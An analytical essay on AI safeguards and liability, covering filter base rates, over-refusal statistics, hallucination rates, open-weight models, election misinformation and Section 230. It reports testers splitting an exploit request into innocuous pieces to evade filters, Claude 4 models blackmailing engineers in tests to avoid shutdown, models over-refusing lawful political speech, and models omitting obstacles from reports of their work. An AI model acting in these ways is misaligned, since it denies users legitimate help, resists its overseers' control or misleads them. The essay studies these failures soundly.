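Users can also hide their aim. The testing firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to write attacks on known software flaws. The filters blocked requests that stated the aim. In ten sessions, the testers split the work into pieces that each looked defensive or educational, without showing the model the target or the overall objective. Four of those sessions produced working attacks, but only after a weaker model had supplied the critical steps. Concealment still works sometimes, but it takes time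 and skill that the student in our example probably doesn't have.

The model may also have the context and still use it poorly. Anthropic's reviewers found that in long conversations the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

### What would have to be known

A student who asks for insults about a classmate may not have decided whether to send them, in which case more records cannot help a service determine what the student will do. Harms differ in what a service would need to know to recognise them and in how much it would lose by refusing every similar request.

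| Request | What decides whether it is harmful | Who could know when the request arrives | Cost of refusing all such requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sexual image of a child | What the picture shows | The service, in most cases | Almost none |
| A realistic nude of a real adult | Whether that person consents | The user and the person depicted | Small: mainly medical and consensual pictures |
| Ten cruel insults | Whether the user will send them, to whom and how often | The user, and sometimes nobody | Considerable: comedy, fiction, rehearsal |
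| A rousing political speech | Who will hear it, when, and how likely they are to act | The speaker, in part | Very large |
| A claim that a named person committed a crime | Whether it is true | Witnesses, and sometimes public records | Very large: journalism, history, complaints |

Insults are difficult to judge because good and bad uses can require identical words. A woman might ask a chatbot to play the former husband who bullied her, so that she can practise answering him. The chatbot's lines have to be cruel for the exercise to be useful. A conversation history would help distinguish her from a student who has asked for insults about the same classmate on ten different days. But it wouldn't show whether the student sent them, and harassment depends on that.

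Whether a speech causes harm can depend on its audience, and a model asked to draft one has no information about who will hear it. In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill argued that people should be free to print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but not to shout it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house.

Many developers seem to have dealt with this uncertainty by refusing nearly everything that involves political violence. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Oversight Board, which reviews moderation decisions on Meta's platforms, tested ten models from six companies in March 2026. It asked them for theoretical justifications of violence against leaders and institutions, and for satirical poems depicting or endorsing it. The models refused 94% of these requests about countries that tolerate criticism of the government and 92% of those about countries that punish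 it. Some refusals were surely right, but the models would probably refuse a philosophy student writing an essay on whether killing a tyrant can be justified, just as they would refuse someone planning to kill one.

A search tool can help check accusations against public figures, because newspapers and courts leave records. It can't establish whether a classmate took money from a till. The user making that accusation may be lying or may be the only honest witness, and a model that did not write unproven accusations would be useless for drafting a complaint to an employer.

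A duty to provide safeguards suits abuse images and fake nudes better than incitement and defamation, which depend on facts outside the service that a filter cannot reliably determine. A conduct rule works better for incitement and defamation in this respect, because a court can wait until those facts exist before ruling.

### Why a good filter refuses mostly innocent people

Even when the wording of a request does help, malicious requests are rare, and this makes filtering expensive. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious. Its filter stops 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly refuses only 1% of the rest:

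$$0.95 \times 100 = 95 \qquad\qquad 0.01 \times 999{,}900 = 9{,}999$$

The filter refuses about 105 innocent requests for every malicious one it stops, and five malicious requests still get through. To refuse equal numbers of innocent and malicious requests, it could refuse only about one in every 10,500 innocent ones.

Whether the filter is worth having depends on what is at stake. Let $H$ be the harm that stopping one malicious request prevents, and $B$ the cost of refusing an innocent one. The filter does more good than harm if

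$$95H > 9{,}999B, \quad\text{or roughly}\quad H > 105B.$$

A fake nude easily passes this test, since the victim may suffer for years and a wrongly refused user usually loses a few minutes. A single insult may well not pass. Blocking help with a weapon that could kill thousands would justify a much worse ratio, and Anthropic accepts that its filters for dangerous cybersecurity work will continue to block some harmless uses. But the company's calculation may differ from society's. In the EU it risks a heavy fine if it fails to prevent fake nudes, while a wrong refusal loses it only some goodwill and perhaps a customer.

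Developers can make wrong refusals less harmful by still giving the user some help. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter account of the earlier Claude Fable 5, a flagged prompt could go to a weaker model instead of being refused, with a message telling the user about the switch. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trains a model to judge whether its answer is safe rather than whether the user means well. The model then gives as much help as it safely can, for example by explaining how a poison works without giving a recipe. In OpenAI's comparisons, GPT-5, which was trained this way, was more helpful than its predecessor o3 and safer on requests that could serve good or bad purposes.

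Giving a partial answer avoids Narayanan and Kapoor's choice between helping and refusing, but it works only where that answer is useful to honest people and useless to people who intend harm. The phishing email has no safer version, because nothing in its text is dangerous.

Another way is to judge accounts rather than single requests. Suppose the million requests come from 50,000 accounts making 20 each, and five of those accounts made all 100 malicious requests. The company has a person review an account only if the filter flags at least three of its 20 requests. If the filter's mistakes are independent, the chance of an innocent account being flagged three times is

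$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{20}{k}\,0.01^{k}\,0.99^{20-k}\approx 0.001.$$

The reviewer would see about 50 innocent accounts and almost certainly all five malicious ones. About one in 11 of the accounts reviewed would be malicious, compared with one in 106 of the requests the filter refused. Narayanan and Kapoor recommended this sort of review. An account with hundreds of requests reveals far more than any one of them, and an analyst can use an actual attack, such as a disinformation campaign, as evidence of what the user intended. Narayanan and Kapoor would require everyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

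The real gain would be smaller, because a filter's mistakes are not independent. A nurse who asks about overdoses or a novelist who writes about stalkers will set off the filter repeatedly. Account review also comes too late to stop the first malicious outputs, and would miss a student who asks for one picture. It requires the company to keep what people write and let its staff read some of it, which many honest users would dislike. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days when they use Fable 5, Mythos 5 or later models that are at least as capable.

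None of this is possible when someone runs an open-weight model on a laptop. Narayanan and Kapoor count monitoring as a notable advantage of closed models. They also thought open models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws, but added substantially to the risk of fake intimate images.

### How often models refuse harmless requests

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. The best recent models rarely do this in their developers' own tests. Anthropic tested its models on benign prompts about sensitive subjects, covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. Fable 5.1 refused none of them without standing instructions, and 0.34% with the instructions used on Anthropic's consumer site. Those instructions also raised its rate of safe responses to harmful prompts from 94.67% to 99.53%, which seems worth the few added refusals.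 The tests left out the separate filters, so people doing legitimate cybersecurity work will be refused more often than these rates.

Models also differ greatly in how often they refuse harmless prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas found rates between 0.26% and 40.70%, with almost no correlation between these rates and how often models complied with harmful prompts ($r=-0.03$). Airavata-7B, which had the highest rate, still complied with 11.70% of harmful prompts. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures, refusing only 0.80% of harmless prompts. Some of the refusals were crude mistakes. Llama-3-8B, for example, refused to respond to a user who was proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that its answer might seem discriminatory.

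A developer can make a model less likely both to help with harmful requests and to refuse harmless ones by improving its understanding of what it reads. Once a model understands well, reducing one of these errors may again increase the other. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but also refused more harmless ones.

None of these rates should be put straight into the arithmetic above, because researchers often choose prompts that are likely to cause refusals, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. *AOR-Bench* (2026), which uses harmless audio that seems harmful, recorded over-refusal rates of 48.80% for Qwen3-Omni and 45.40% for MiMo-V2-Omni. These tests also can't measure the problem that Narayanan and Kapoor described. Testers label each prompt harmless or harmful from its content, so a model can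 get a perfect score and still be unable to tell which emails are phishing.

Tests on controversial but lawful speech come closer to that problem. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University that campaigns for free expression, gave eight models 64 prompts each in August and September 2025. The topics included transgender athletes, responsibility for the war in Ukraine and whether Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory. The researchers used 24 prompts to ask for the arguments behind a position and 40 to ask for a Facebook post promoting one.

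| Model | Arguments accepted | Facebook posts accepted | All prompts | Same company's model in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not tested |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% | 95% | Not tested |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% | Not tested |
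| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | 53% | Not tested |

Claude Sonnet 4 explained every position it was asked to but refused 42% of requests for posts. One plausible reason is that a post is ready to publish, and the model can't distinguish an ordinary campaigner from someone running a network of fake accounts. Refusing the campaigner protects nobody, because they can write the post themselves in five minutes. Only the two Chinese models refused to give arguments. Those refusals were always on subjects sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre, and had nothing to do with missing context about the user.

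The researchers chose the topics themselves, submitted each prompt once, in English, and looked only at the first reply. They counted answers that contradicted the request as refusals. They used more prompts than in 2024, so the comparison between years is rough, though the improvement at Google and Anthropic is too large to come from the extra prompts alone. Newer models have since replaced most of those in the table.

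The companies' written rules were less encouraging. All eight except xAI had a hate speech policy, but only Mistral AI defined precisely which groups it protected. DeepSeek prohibited content that was merely "vulgar". The same seven had rules on disinformation, but none both defined the term and explained which harm justified the restriction. The Future of Free Speech judged these policies by international human rights standards, which were written mainly for governments, and a private company may reasonably set stricter rules for its own product. Even so, users can't tell from such vague rules whether a refusal was a mistake.

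The Oversight Board's tests show how uneven refusals can be. The Board asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical poems criticising leaders and institutions in ten countries and territories, repeating each prompt five times. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about places that permit such criticism, including Britain, Japan and the United States, and 34% of those about places that punish it, such as China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. The requests came from Australia, where the criticism is legal.

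The Board couldn't identify the cause, and Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate even though it permits criticism. But the refusals were avoidable, since Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% in the first group and 59% in the second. Part of Claude Opus 4's explanation for one refusal was that the material might be "used in ways I cannot predict or control". The Board warns that a model's explanations are not reliable evidence of why it refused, and this reason would also apply to almost any flyer, including one criticising King Charles.

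## How far developers can control what a model produces

Developers have much more control over how likely a chatbot is to give a certain kind of answer than over any single answer. No developer decides in advance how its chatbot will respond to a request for a flyer about King Charles. But the Oversight Board reported refusal rates from zero to 59% on the same requests, and differences that large come mostly from how companies build their products. How much control developers have depends on the means they use, from the choice of training data to the handling of complaints.

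### From training data to complaints

A developer can first influence what a model produces when it selects the training data. Software scores each document or picture for unwanted content, and the developer removes those above a chosen score. In November 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, having removed from its training data any picture that a classifier rated as even slightly likely to be explicit. The filter also removed many ordinary photographs of people, and users complained that the new model drew bodies badly. Two weeks later the company released version 2.1 with a much looser filter.

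Filtering can work better for rare knowledge. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained language models without documents relevant to biological weapons. Filtering did not hurt the models' performance on unrelated subjects, and further training did not easily restore the missing knowledge. However, the models could still use such information if a search tool supplied it.

Developers cannot filter out cruelty in the same way, because a model can learn it from novels and court reports. An image generator trained on images of consenting adults' bodies and ordinary photographs of faces can combine the two into a nude of the classmate. Filtering mistakes are also slow to correct, since a developer that finds bad data after training may have to repeat much of the work. Anthropic has studied a more flexible method, which keeps knowledge with both good and bad uses in separate modules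 of the network. The company could then switch a module on or off to control whether the model can use that knowledge.

In post-training, the developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, either by giving it examples of good answers or by scoring its own attempts. The model can then refuse harmful requests that nobody thought to list, but it also refuses some harmless ones. The developer has to retest the whole model after each round of training because a change meant for one subject can affect others.

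A deployer can then put standing instructions, often called a system prompt, in front of every conversation. These cost almost nothing and can take effect within minutes. In the tests of Claude Fable 5.1 described earlier, the instructions from Anthropic's consumer site prevented most of the unsafe responses that remained. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to fail to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. A firm that pays to use the same models in its own product has to write such instructions itself.

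Instructions can do damage just as quickly. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in public replies on X. xAI blamed instructions that had been active for 16 hours, including one not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. It said the underlying model had not changed.

Filters are separate programs that check the prompt, the output or both. A company can tighten them the same day, but they add computing costs and delay, besides refusing innocent people. How much a filter adds to refusal training depends on whether both fail on the same requests. Suppose the model complies with 5% of harmful requests and the filter misses 5%. If the failures are independent, the share that gets past both is

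$$0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025,$$

or 0.25%. If the filter misses exactly the requests that the model complies with, the share is still 5% and the filter has achieved nothing. The true figure is usually somewhere in between, and a company has to test the two together to find it.

Account monitoring looks for patterns across many requests. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes combining automated classifiers with a team that investigates coordinated abuse. Monitoring has the privacy and delay drawbacks discussed earlier, but it can also show roughly how common abuse is. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, in an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, about 0.002% contained requests that broke the company's election rules. That would be about five conversations, a count that could easily arise if the true rate were half or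 twice as high. The count also leaves out any violations the analysis failed to recognise.

Correction after complaints is the last resort. The company can delete a picture, suspend an account or block a kind of request, and it can retrain the model later. Correcting a false statement about one person is hard. In 2023 an Australian mayor, Brian Hood, complained that ChatGPT described him as having gone to prison for bribery, when he had reported the bribery. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off when it was about to write his name. Such a block stops the falsehood, but it also stops true statements about him and anyone else called Brian Hood. OpenAI had no dependable way to remove only the false claim from the model's billions of parameters.

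### Nobody can read every output

A company with a popular chatbot can't have people check all its answers before users see them. OpenAI said in July 2025 that ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts a day. At ten seconds per answer, checking them all would take about 870,000 people working eight-hour shifts every day.

Developers can reasonably say that nobody can inspect every output of a chatbot, but that excuse is weak for a single feature that posts images publicly, such as Grok's on X. Grok posted roughly 4.6 million images there in the 11 days that the Center for Countering Digital Hate studied. At five seconds per image, about 73 people working eight hours a day could have looked at all of them, and far fewer would have been needed if software had passed on only the doubtful ones. Privacy would not have been much of an obstacle either, because Grok was about to make the images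 public.

Companies rely on tests instead, and tests leave some uncertainty even when the results are perfect. In April 2026 Anthropic reported a test with 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests about elections. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600. If each harmful request is an independent trial with failure rate $p$, the highest rate that 300 clean results leave plausible, at the usual 95% confidence, satisfies

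$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05, \qquad p\approx 1\%.$$

So the perfect score is compatible with one failure in every 100 harmful requests. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, Anthropic would need about 300,000 trials without a failure, and even then it would learn little about requests unlike those in the test. When Anthropic simulated influence operations over several turns of conversation, Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 90% of the time. The released products add monitoring and standing instructions, which should improve those scores. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise found that safeguards are improving but that determined users still sometimes defeat them.

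### How often models guess

Chance helps explain why a model makes a particular mistake, but developers have a good deal of influence over how often it makes one. The best evidence comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, which puts difficult factual questions to them in a test called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" ignores the questions that a model answers correctly. It is the share of the others on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of holding back:

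$$h=\frac{W}{W+A}$$

Here $W$ is the number of wrong answers and $A$ is the number of questions the model declined to answer or answered only in part. A lucky guess counts as correct, so it doesn't appear in the rate.

In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from that model's launch in October, gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at their maximum effort setting and the Google models at "high", but this difference is unlikely to account for such a wide range.

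The questions are hard by design, so these figures do not mean that 59% of what GPT-6.2 Astra tells people is false. Artificial Analysis (2026) explained in October that, for the latest version, it had removed questions that models had already mastered. GPT-6.2 Astra also got more questions right than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2. A model that answers many questions correctly may be more useful, even if it often guesses, than one that can answer few and declines the rest.

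Suppose a bold model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 59% of the rest, while a cautious model answers 400 correctly and gives wrong answers to 4% of the rest. The bold model gives 236 wrong answers and the cautious one 24, so someone who switches to the bold model gets 200 more right answers and 212 more wrong ones. That may be a fair exchange for someone who checks every answer, but it is a terrible one for someone asking whether a classmate has a criminal record, because a wrong guess could be a false accusation.

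Developers influence the rate through what they reward in training. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, pointed out that many tests give no marks for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Suppose instead that a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses $c$ points and holding back scores zero. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing pays only when

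$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model scores best by always guessing. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three, guessing helps only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. The firms that publish rankings also affect whether models guess. In its overall index, Artificial Analysis gives accuracy twice the weight of avoiding wrong guesses. This is defensible, but it rewards developers more for adding knowledge than for training models not to guess when unsure.

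OpenAI could reasonably argue that its customers want a model that attempts hard questions, but it would struggle to argue that so much guessing is unavoidable when a competitor's model guesses so little.

### When good behaviour does not carry over

Training can work in the situations a developer tests and fail in others, which researchers call poor generalisation. Anthropic had this problem with its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Nearly all their safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, which had been enough for chatbots, but the tests gave the models tools and let them act.

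*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to fix this, first by training on situations much like the tests. About 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to misbehave reduced misconduct on the tests only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of them to about 1%. But training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received some of this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, yet it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

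A less direct method worked better. The researchers trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, such as whether to break a rule to reach a reasonable goal. The model was not in the dilemma and had no tools. This training matched the best earlier result with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and the model also did better on the separate audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, as misconduct rose to 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles.

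In other experiments, the researchers trained models on documents about those principles and on stories of AIs behaving well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail.

Poor generalisation is partly a consequence of training methods, and developers can reduce it, though how far is uncertain. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and they acknowledge that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they did not try. In the December 2026 *Interpretability team priorities update*, about the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, Jack Lindsey still found that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He wrote that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

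Earlier training also affects what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained each of two models on documents describing a different set of intended values, then gave both the same final training. The models ended up with different values, which an inspection of the final examples alone would not have revealed.

These experiments mostly concern what a model does without being asked, while the classmate's problem began with a user's request. Still, they are a warning about how regulators test safeguards. If a regulator published its test prompts for fake nudes, a developer could train the model on them and pass, and the model might still produce the picture inside a photo editor that nobody had tested. Regulators should therefore keep at least some test cases secret and test the finished product as well as the model.

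### What changes when people download the model

The owner of a hosted model can keep working on all of these controls after release, but the developer of an open-weight model loses most of them once people download the model.

| Means of control | Hosted model | Downloaded copy of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer can change it in the next version | Missing knowledge stays missing unless someone adds it |
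| Refusal training | The developer can update it for all users | It comes with the copy, but further training can weaken it |
| System instructions | The company offering the service sets them | Whoever runs the copy sets them |
| Filters | The company can make them compulsory | Whoever runs the copy can leave them out |
| Account monitoring | The company can link requests to accounts | None on a private computer |
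| Correction | A fix can reach every user at once | A fix reaches only those who install it |

Safeguards can also be lost by accident. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that further training could weaken a model's refusals even when the new data were harmless. A hospital that adapts an open-weight model to summarise patients' notes might therefore make it less safe without meaning to. Some companies also let customers adapt a hosted model, but the host can test the altered version and withdraw it.

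Control over a model's output depends largely on who runs the copy. A company that offers an open-weight model to the public from its own servers can add instructions, filters and user accounts, just as OpenAI can with ChatGPT. If it fails to do so, it has the same excuse as any other host. A student who runs the model on a laptop is the difficult case, because nobody else can add these controls.

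Open-weight models are also less capable than the best hosted ones. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in October, the gap between the two groups widened from 3 points to 12, and the developer of the highest-scoring "open" model had not yet released its weights. The gap gives society some time to prepare for the dangers of the most advanced models, but it doesn't protect a classmate from fake nudes, which people were already making with altered versions of an image generator from 2022.

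### The same model without the website

A company can keep full custody of a model and still offer it without some of its safeguards. People can use Claude on Anthropic's website or through other firms' software, which sends it requests through a developer interface. On the website, standing instructions call for political neutrality, and a banner directs people with questions about registration or polling places to TurboVote, a non-partisan service. A firm that builds a voter guide through the developer interface does not automatically get that banner.

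This difference mattered before the November midterms. Innovating for the Public Good, an American nonprofit, commissioned tests of seven AI services, using common Google searches as the questions. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated on a stated fact, and that 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information in one in three answers, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten.

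Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had found similar results on the web interface, according to NPR's November report, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers.

Anthropic had given a similar explanation during the 2024 election campaign, when journalists tested several models through developer interfaces. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that the company told the journalists its election safeguards would reach the Claude chatbot first and that it hoped to improve the developer version later. By October 2026, the company had had more than two years to make that improvement.

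Both sides' accounts raise a problem for Anthropic. If the safeguards were missing and would have helped, voters who use other firms' products built on Claude may get worse answers than voters who use Anthropic's own site. If the website did no better, its safeguards weren't fixing the errors. A banner might still have helped a voter who received a wrong written answer, if the voter followed its link.

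Anthropic's good scores in April do not contradict the nonprofit's findings, because the two measured different things. Anthropic had tested whether its models were balanced, refused misuse, and searched the web when asked about the midterms. Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95%, but a model can run a search and still report last year's deadline. After the election, Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that the company's safeguards had pointed people to reliable sources and that misuse had remained rare, but neither result shows that the models' answers were correct.

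Accurate election information matters most on Election Day, when there is the least time to correct a mistake. More than 5% of American conversations on Claude.ai concerned elections or voting on the day of the midterms, compared with about 0.51% in the week that Anthropic analysed beforehand.

Other services could also improve. States United's *AI and Elections* found that ChatGPT and Google AI gave incomplete and inconsistent answers to common voter questions, though accuracy was improving. In Gardner's tests, the services failed to answer 32% of voting questions in Spanish and 14% of the same questions in English, a gap that a company testing only in English would have missed.

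### What reasonable control could mean

It would be unreasonable to require that a hosted model never produce a harmful output, but too lenient to excuse every failure as chance. A court or regulator could ask how often the product fails, how serious the harm is, and what competitors achieve at a similar cost. Giving voters a false deadline in one answer out of 10,000 may be tolerable. An error rate of one in three is hard to defend when another service's is one in ten and the developer could easily have the product send voters to the election office's website.

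The company should also test the product that people will use, including the version it sells to developers. Anthropic could keep its election safeguards on by default in the developer version, or tell customers plainly which safeguards they have to supply themselves. Some customers have good reasons to switch a safeguard off, such as a firm testing its own filters, and the company can check who they are before allowing it. A small deployer can't retrain the model it rents, but it would be fair to expect it to choose a suitable model, write sensible instructions, add a filter and test the result.

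Speed matters after a failure because the company still controls the service. X announced its main restriction on Grok nearly two weeks after French ministers went to prosecutors. It could have switched the feature off on the first day while it worked on a better filter. It is usually reasonable to expect a company to do this when the feature isn't essential.

The developer of an open-weight model has to do most of its safety work before release. It can filter the training data, train the model to refuse, and then have testers try to undo those safeguards. Before publishing the weights, it can also offer the model as a hosted service for a few months to learn how people misuse it. After release, it can publish corrections, warn the companies that host copies, and stop distributing a version that proves dangerous. Expecting it to monitor every private copy would amount to a ban on open release.

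What the developer should do before release depends on the harm. For fake nudes, carefully selecting the training data is probably the most durable protection, although it can make the model much less useful to artists and other honest users, as happened with Stable Diffusion 2.0. The EU's test of adequate safeguards allows that loss to be considered. For cruel messages, no safeguard in the weights would stop the student without ruining the model for novelists, so it makes little sense to require one.

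Some developers will find that testers can restore a dangerous ability within a day. They then have to decide whether to release the weights at all, which they fully control. If the ability is making fake nudes, releasing a model that makes them better or more easily would add to the harm, though the developer can point out that older models already make them. If the ability is helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and no available model has it, the developer should not release the weights.

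## When the company counts as the speaker

Even a developer with good control over its chatbot may not have to answer for a false statement, because a court first has to decide whose statement it was. Suppose a café owner who is thinking of hiring the classmate asks a chatbot about her, and it invents a conviction for theft. No employee of the company wrote that sentence, and the café owner asked an innocent question. The classmate can't sue the chatbot, because it isn't a person and has no money. Her legal options depend on how a court classifies the sentence.

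| How a court classifies the sentence | The classmate's claim | The main defence |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own statement | Defamation, against the company | The company took reasonable care |
| The user's statement | Defamation, against a user who repeats it | The company has immunity for other people's content |
| A fault in a product | Product liability or negligent design | The design was reasonably safe, or product law doesn't cover words |
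| Nobody's speech | Defamation fits badly, so she may need a new statute | Nobody made a statement about her |

Companies may want to count as the speaker in some cases and not in others, which can get them into trouble. In 2024 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against TikTok over a dangerous challenge that its algorithm had recommended to a child. The judges reasoned that if a platform's recommendations are its own expression, they can't also be someone else's content. A court could apply the same reasoning to an AI company that claims a free-speech right in its chatbot's words.

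### Who created the words

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, gives online services immunity for other people's content. Under it, nobody may treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that "another information content provider" supplied. A content provider is anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. If the student posts a lie about the classmate on X, the classmate can sue the student but not X. But one piece of content can have several creators, and a service has no immunity for what it helped to create.

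Courts usually ask whether the company materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. In 2008 a federal appeals court considered Roommates.com, a flat-sharing site that made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children. Housing law restricts such questions, so the court denied the site immunity for asking them, but it upheld the site's immunity for what users typed in an open comments box.

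Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, applied this test to different ways of building an answer. A system that only quotes has the best claim to immunity, because courts have long protected the snippets of text under search results. One snippet put Colin O'Kroley's name next to the words "indecency with a child", which came from a different case in the same list of court decisions. He sued Google and lost because every word came from someone else's page. But a service can itself change the meaning of the text it quotes. When someone asked Google what to do during a seizure, it displayed a medical site's list of things not to do as if it were the advice. Henderson and his colleagues doubt that immunity would cover such a change.

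A system that searches the web and then summarises is harder to classify because it starts from other people's pages but can add claims that none of them contains. A 2023 study of AI search engines found that the cited pages fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences. Today's systems are probably better, but a single invented sentence is enough for a lawsuit. A company has the weakest case that it isn't the speaker when its chatbot composes freely, since the chatbot is producing new text.

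The user's request matters too. A user who asks for a story about a robber called Brian Lee and then posts it as news has made the false accusation. But if someone asks what crimes Brian Lee has committed and the chatbot makes one up, the company has made the accusation. Some requests fall in between. Google's Bard, an early chatbot, declined to say what Henderson was accused of, but when a prompt began by telling it to be a great private investigator, it invented misconduct and fake quotations. The user had asked for an investigation, which is not really a request for false claims.

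Section 230 could also discourage companies from improving their models. A company that pays people to write model answers for training looks more like an author than one that trains on whatever the internet contains, so the more careful company could have less immunity. Henderson and colleagues would address this with another part of Section 230, which protects good-faith efforts to remove objectionable material. They argue that trying to stop a model from making false statements shouldn't increase a company's liability.

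Jess Miers, the critic of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, argued in 2023 that Section 230 should protect chatbots in general, partly because they derive their answers from other people's material. This argument is persuasive when a user supplies the lie and asks the chatbot to correct the grammar. It is much weaker for the classmate's conviction, which appears in no source and so has no other "information content provider." Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch and two of the law's drafters have suggested that Section 230 doesn't cover generative AI. The companies seem unsure that it protects them. Section 230 decided none of the three American cases described below, and in the newest one Google asked the judge to dismiss on other grounds.

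### Whether an output is protected speech

A company without immunity can still rely on the First Amendment. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) argue that the amendment covers AI output generally. Companies have speech rights and can use a model to promote their own views, but the three concede that this argument is difficult for sentences that nobody at the company could have predicted. They rely more on users' rights to speak with a chatbot's help and to receive information. Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* traces the right to receive information to *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that restricted the delivery of communist propaganda from abroad. Americans had a right to read the material, so the foreign authors' own rights did not matter.

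Salib (2024) disagrees in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*. He points out that developers build chatbots to say almost anything, including things neither the developer nor the user has ever thought. He concludes that a chatbot's answer is no more the developer's message than a child's remark is her parents', and no more the user's than a librarian's answer would be. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) challenges the argument from listeners by comparing an output to the crash of a tree falling in a forest, which isn't speech even if somebody hears it.

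Salib is persuasive about the company's own rights, but the comparison with a tree doesn't settle the user's. People can learn about vaccines or the governor from a chatbot's outputs, which they can't do from a falling tree. If outputs had no protection at all, a state could keep people uninformed by forbidding chatbots to criticise its governor while allowing praise. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) similarly argues that denying protection ignores the people in the conversation. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, offers a more practical approach. He would consider whether a restriction affects human speakers or listeners, and whether it favours a viewpoint. A judge could do that without deciding whether software can speak.

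Protection would not make false accusations lawful, because the established exceptions, including defamation, would apply to AI output as they do to human writing (Volokh, 2024, *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*). But the limits on defamation suits would apply too. Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI?* traces these limits to *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), where the Supreme Court worried that fear of ruinous damages would also silence people with true things to say. The Court therefore required public officials, and later other public figures, to prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A private person like the classmate usually has to prove only carelessness.

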